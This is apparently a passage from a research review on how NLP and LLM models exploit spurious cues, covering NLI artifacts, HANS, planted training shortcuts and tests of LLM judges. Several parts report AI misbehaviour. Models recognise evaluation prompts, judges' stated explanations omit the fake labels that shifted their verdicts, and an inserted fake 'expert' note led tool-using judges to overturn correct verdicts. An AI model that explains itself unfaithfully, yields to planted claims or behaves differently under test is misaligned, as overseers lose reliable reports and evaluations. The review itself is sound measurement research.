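Models may recognise tests partly by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small language models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details. The share was about 60% in models near 12 billion parameters, which more often recalled a benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.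 A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these are sensible, since a question with four lettered options is usually a test.

Matching prompts on format removes the format cues a model could use to recognise a test. A model that recognises most real tests by their layout could score 0.5 on format-matched prompts and still behave differently in most evaluations. The matched score measures only whether the model can recognise a test without those cues.

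The same problem affects the hip study. Older people break their hips more often, and an X-ray shows signs of age, so a model that gives older patients higher scores is using real evidence about risk. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether this is acceptable depends on how a hospital uses the model. A system that diagnoses alone can benefit from patient and hospital-process information. A radiologist who already knows the patient's age and history needs to learn what the image adds, and may count that information twice if the model's score includes it.

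They simulated the radiologist by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The matched AUC is therefore more relevant for a radiologist. Matching on age would hide a legitimate part of the performance of a system working alone.

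## Experiments that change the content or the cue

In the hip study, each fracture X-ray and its matched control came from different patients, who could differ in ways the records didn't capture. Experiments avoid this problem by giving the same model two versions of one item, though most edits change more than one thing.

### Rewriting the premise by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, changed the content while keeping the cue. They trained one version of the language model RoBERTa on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which labelled 70% of the test items correctly, and another on both sentences, which labelled 91% correctly. They then selected items that either the hypothesis-only version or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases got right, because these are the most likely to contain artifacts.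 They rewrote each item's premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis.

In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the premise is that she is walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A hypothesis-only model gets the same input both times and must give the same answer, so it can't be right on both.

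The table shows how often the full model gave the new label, with 50 items in each cell.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average accuracy was 73%. A model that ignored the premise would get nearly all of these items wrong, so this is strong evidence that RoBERTa uses the premise. Accuracy was 75% to 76% on another 300 edited items from a related task, deciding whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

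Accuracy was only 42% on neutral items edited to become entailments, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. The model got 90% of the entailments that started as contradictions, so it has no general trouble with edited entailments. Neutral hypotheses usually add a detail, such as a reason for what someone is doing, and the model may keep answering "neutral" because of that detail even when the new premise supports it. The boundary between neutral and entailment can also be debatable. A second annotator relabelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the kappa of 0.78 corresponds to agreement on roughly 85% of them.

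To check that the new premises didn't contain obvious giveaways, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the simple classifier on the edited items. It got 16% on the SNLI items, where guessing would get 33%, and 24.3% on the others, where guessing would get 50%. The scores are low partly because many items were chosen because they had been answered correctly before the edit. Still, a few telltale words in the new premises can't explain RoBERTa's success.

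### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Hand-editing limits a study to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test and reached a more mixed answer:

1. Take the items to which the model answers "entailment" or "contradiction".
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. The two sentences should now be unrelated, so the correct answer is "neutral".
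3. Count how often the model changes its answer to the expected one. This share is the model's attentiveness.

They adapted the test to ten datasets, including some where the right answer for a mismatched pair is "not a paraphrase" or "no answer". These are the ranges across up to 12 fine-tuned models.

| Dataset | Task | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 97.0–100% |
| MNLI | NLI | 46.9–81.8% |
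| PAWS | detecting paraphrases | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading comprehension | 97.6–99.5% |

A model that didn't use the premise would score zero, so even the lowest-scoring MNLI model used it on about half of the items. But the MNLI models kept between 18% and 53% of their answers when given an unrelated premise.

A partial-input baseline's accuracy does not reliably predict whether the full model is attentive. The baseline beats guessing by a wide margin on both MNLI and the reading comprehension datasets, yet the full models for reading comprehension were over 95% attentive. In these datasets, a large lead over guessing could occur whether or not the full model was attentive, but where the lead was under 10 points, nearly all the full models were attentive.

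GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to about 62% with two or three per label, although its accuracy improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the benchmark. The worked examples may also have led it to use patterns specific to MNLI, where a premise and its hypothesis are normally about the same thing.

Adding mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data fixed the problem in a fine-tuned model. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. This doesn't show that the model stopped using cues in the hypothesis, because it may have learned to recognise unrelated pairs and still use those cues on the rest.

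Swapping in a random premise also changes a structural cue, the premise's word overlap with the hypothesis. An unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relied entirely on word overlap would pass, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. The swap therefore tests whether the premise affects the model's output, but it can't show whether the effect comes from the premise's meaning or from word overlap.

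### Shuffling the evidence in a benchmark

Shao uses the same kind of swap to audit benchmarks, and combines two measures:

Metadata ratio = accuracy using metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

Evidence effect = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

Metadata here means variables such as question type. The gold labels don't change, so this test can be run without knowing the correct answer for a shuffled item. That matters for SNLI, which Elazar and colleagues had to exclude. When they checked 50 random SNLI pairs, only 70% were neutral, because the premises are photo captions and two captions that mention "a man" seem to describe the same man.

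| Benchmark | Evidence effect, simple word-based classifier | Evidence effect, transformer language models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1 point | 26 to 37 points |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 13 points | 63 to 68 points |
| HotpotQA (rebuilt with new labels) | about 0 | at most 0.2 points |

A researcher who used only the simple classifier would have concluded that the premises in SNLI don't matter. Shao therefore recommends repeating any near-zero result with stronger models. The HotpotQA result stayed near zero, but it is a poor test of whether the evidence matters, because 578 of the 600 test items have the same label and a model can get 96% by always choosing it.

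Shao also built an artificial version of HotpotQA to show that a metadata check can miss a problem. Its metadata ratio is 0.643, which doesn't look alarming, yet shuffling the evidence has no effect. The ratio is hard to interpret because it is the same when metadata accuracy and full accuracy are both 50% as when both are 80%. After correction for guessing, the ratio in the artificial example drops to 0.03, which means the metadata barely predicts the labels even though the system ignores the evidence.

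Shao found no natural benchmark like this. The other stated limits are that the metadata features are hand-picked, that the study used only eight shuffles and four transformers, and that the test measures sensitivity to which evidence is present, not the quality of the reasoning. The FEVER result illustrates this last limit. When one model received shuffled evidence, it declined to judge the claim on at least 1,980 of 2,000 items. It evidently detected that the evidence was about something else, but it could have done so by comparing names.

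### HANS and word overlap

The best-known test for a structural cue in NLI is HANS, the challenge set that Joshi and colleagues compared with ordinary MNLI items. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In MNLI's training data, they found 2,158 entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and only 261 such pairs that aren't entailed. A model could do well on these pairs by assuming that this overlap means entailment. HANS tests for this assumption and two narrower versions of it.

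| Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| It entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| It entails any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

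For each assumption, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, and used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction they needed.

Four models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" to almost everything. On the pairs where the assumptions fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did best on the first type, where it got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" but none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

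Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so the cue stays constant while the correct answer varies. The results show that these models often fail to use word order, but some of that failure may come from unfamiliar grammar, as Joshi and colleagues argued.

### Editing out a cue

Unlike HANS, Ravuru and Srivastava's tests of ten MNLI cues change the cue. GPT-4o rewrites an item to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation is the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The classifier then processes both versions, and the tests measure the average change in the probability it assigns to the label that the cue favours. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers that probability significantly, by more than 3 percentage points.

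The models didn't always use a cue that correlated strongly with the label. The odds of contradiction are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this combination. BERT used three other contradiction cues that RoBERTa did not, though both had trained on the same data.

The same procedure found no dependence on any of 13 word cues in two sets of film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the task is supposed to measure. That explains why the words aren't spurious cues, but not why removing them leaves the output unchanged. A more likely reason is that an edit that preserves the sentiment replaces one word of praise with another, so the output could stay the same even if the classifier depends heavily on words of praise in general.

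### False labels on answers

Researchers can also add a cue to an item without changing its text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked two language-model judges to choose the better of two answers, each with a made-up label, then swapped the labels and asked again. For example, one answer might be labeled as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025. Both versions of the prompt contain the same words, so extra length can't explain a difference in the judges' choices.

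The study used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 16 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as from an unknown source, by 18 points. None of the judges' written explanations mentioned a label.

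The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it as the difference between two selection rates, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o therefore changed at least 30 of its 100 verdicts. The smallest shifts, such as 4 points for Gemini's preference for newer stories, could be due to chance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for stories, as shifts in percentage points towards the 2025 label or the "educated" label.

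| Judge | Date: shift | Date: explanations that mention it | Education: shift | Education: explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect on any judge.

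Explanations mentioned the labels much more often for factual questions, where Qwen3 referred to the author's education in 76% of cases and to the date in 57%. But it also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of cases, although that label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor test of whether its verdict depends on a label, because it can omit a label that changed the verdict and mention one that made little difference.

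These experiments clearly show that the judges' verdicts depend on the labels, but it is less clear whether the judges were wrong to use them. The judges could not detect that the labels were false, and an expert's answer to a scientific question is more likely to be correct. A recent answer may also be more accurate. Preferring a story because of its date is much harder to defend, so Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift is the clearer fault.

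The judges in both studies are at least a year old and could only read. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested newer judges that can run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent has completed its task. They added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and reached a confident conclusion, which was always the opposite of the judge's original verdict. They ran each judge three times with the note and three times without it, and took the majority verdict in each condition to reduce random variation.

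The note overturned some correct verdicts for all four judges on all five datasets, up to 40% in the worst case. On four of the five datasets, it was more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. Even a reviewer's remark that they had "only skimmed" the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

Adding a note also makes the input longer, so a careful test needs a placebo note. In a related task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of the same length, while a note asserting that an error was present had a much larger effect. The model was therefore responding to the claim, not just to the extra text or the mention of an expert. The main experiment didn't include this placebo, so some of its flips may be random, but random variation is unlikely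 to explain a flip rate of 40%.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues then used another language model to compare each judge's investigations with and without the note. It classified 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges as cases where the judge had checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Those judges also flipped more often in longer investigations, which the researchers interpret as a sign that judges that do more work are more affected. But difficult tasks probably take longer to investigate and leave more doubt, so difficulty could produce the same pattern.

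### Planting a shortcut in training

Researchers don't know in advance which cues an ordinary model has learned. Planting a shortcut in the training data gives them much more control, because they know what the cue is and how well it predicts the label.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses artificial data to vary how much a shortcut stands out (its availability) without changing how well it predicts the label (its predictivity). Each item has two hidden quantities, a core feature whose sign matches the label 90% of the time and a shortcut whose sign matches it less often. The researchers turn these into a list of 100 numbers, and can make the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the list.

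After training, they test the network on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations, including many where the two features point to different labels. For each feature, they compare how often the network answers "positive" when the feature is positive and when it is negative. Then:

Reliance = |difference for the shortcut| − |difference for the core feature|

A network that only copies the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. Because both features carry information, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and call the result the shortcut bias.

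When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it to the more predictive core feature. The paper also gives a theoretical account for a wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference.

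The effect also appeared in images. A standard image network trained on pictures of a circle and a square relied on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. They relied on it less when the researchers removed patches of it or its colour.

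In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted shortcuts in two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, Singh put negative training reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

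When capitalisation was applied to 99% of the training reviews, Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Both models were almost perfect on reviews that still had the cue. The speaker labels reduced accuracy less, to 84.2% for Gemma and about 70% for Llama.

The two tests aren't equivalent, however. The reviews in this dataset are already in lower case, so the supposedly clean test reviews all had the cue for "positive". A model that copied the cue would call every review positive and get about half of them right, as Llama did. In the speaker test, the cue was absent, so the model had to rely on whatever else it had learned. Swapping the two speaker labels would have been a closer comparison.

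Singh also planted a more natural shortcut by choosing MNLI training pairs so that high word overlap nearly always meant entailment. Llama then got 95.8% on test pairs that followed this pattern and 81.1% on a balanced set. The models depended on overlap more than before, but they didn't rely on it alone.

Singh used probes on the models' activations to explain these differences. The probes recovered the speaker labels almost perfectly, even though the labels did less harm than capitalisation. Singh argues that a shortcut does harm when its direction in the activations aligns with the task's direction. This fits the capitalisation result, but the speaker labels had low alignment and still lowered Llama's score by more than 20 points.

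None of these experiments tests a feature-only probe against a planted shortcut. The reliance measure is close to such a test, because its first term also measures how well structure predicts the output. If a network answers "positive" half the time, a difference of 0.6 for the shortcut corresponds to a probe AUC of 0.80. But the shortcut and the core feature are unrelated by design on the grid, whereas a feature-only probe normally has to work on test items where the cue and the correct answer are correlated.

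A researcher could check this directly with Singh's set-up by training models with different amounts of the capitalisation cue, then fitting a probe to each model's answers on reviews where capitals match the label 80% of the time. Conditional recoverability should be highest for the models that change the most answers when the capitals are reversed. The researcher could also make the reviews that go against the cue harder to classify, to measure how often the probe gives a false alarm.

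### What an edit can spoil

An edit meant to preserve the correct answer sometimes changes it. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of their accepted edits and found that 94 kept the gold label, but their threshold for dependence is a change of only 3 points. If 6% of the edits reversed the label and the classifier's probability correctly fell by 80 points on each, the average would fall by 4.8 points even if the classifier didn't depend on the cue. These errors may not all shift the probability in the same direction, and the many null results suggest that this isn't a general problem, but a change barely above the threshold is still weak evidence of dependence.

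Edits can also remove or introduce other cues. Taking "never" out of a sentence may shorten it, and lowering word overlap usually means adding rarer words. When an item contained several of the cues under test, Ravuru and Srivastava generally removed them all at once. They therefore describe each measured effect as an upper limit on what that cue contributes.

A model may also change its answer just because the input is unnatural. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues rejected the simplest test of attentiveness, which gives a full model the hypothesis with no premise. The model has never encountered such an input, so its answer could reflect confusion instead of reliance on the hypothesis. The same objection applies to Pan and colleagues' removal of the candidate turn from a conversation. Some of HANS's template sentences are strange too, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker."

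A control edit can detect some of these effects, as the placebo note did for the tool-using judge. In NLI, a researcher could reword each item twice, removing the cue in one version and keeping it in the other. If the model changes its answer about equally often for both versions, the rewording is causing the changes rather than the cue.
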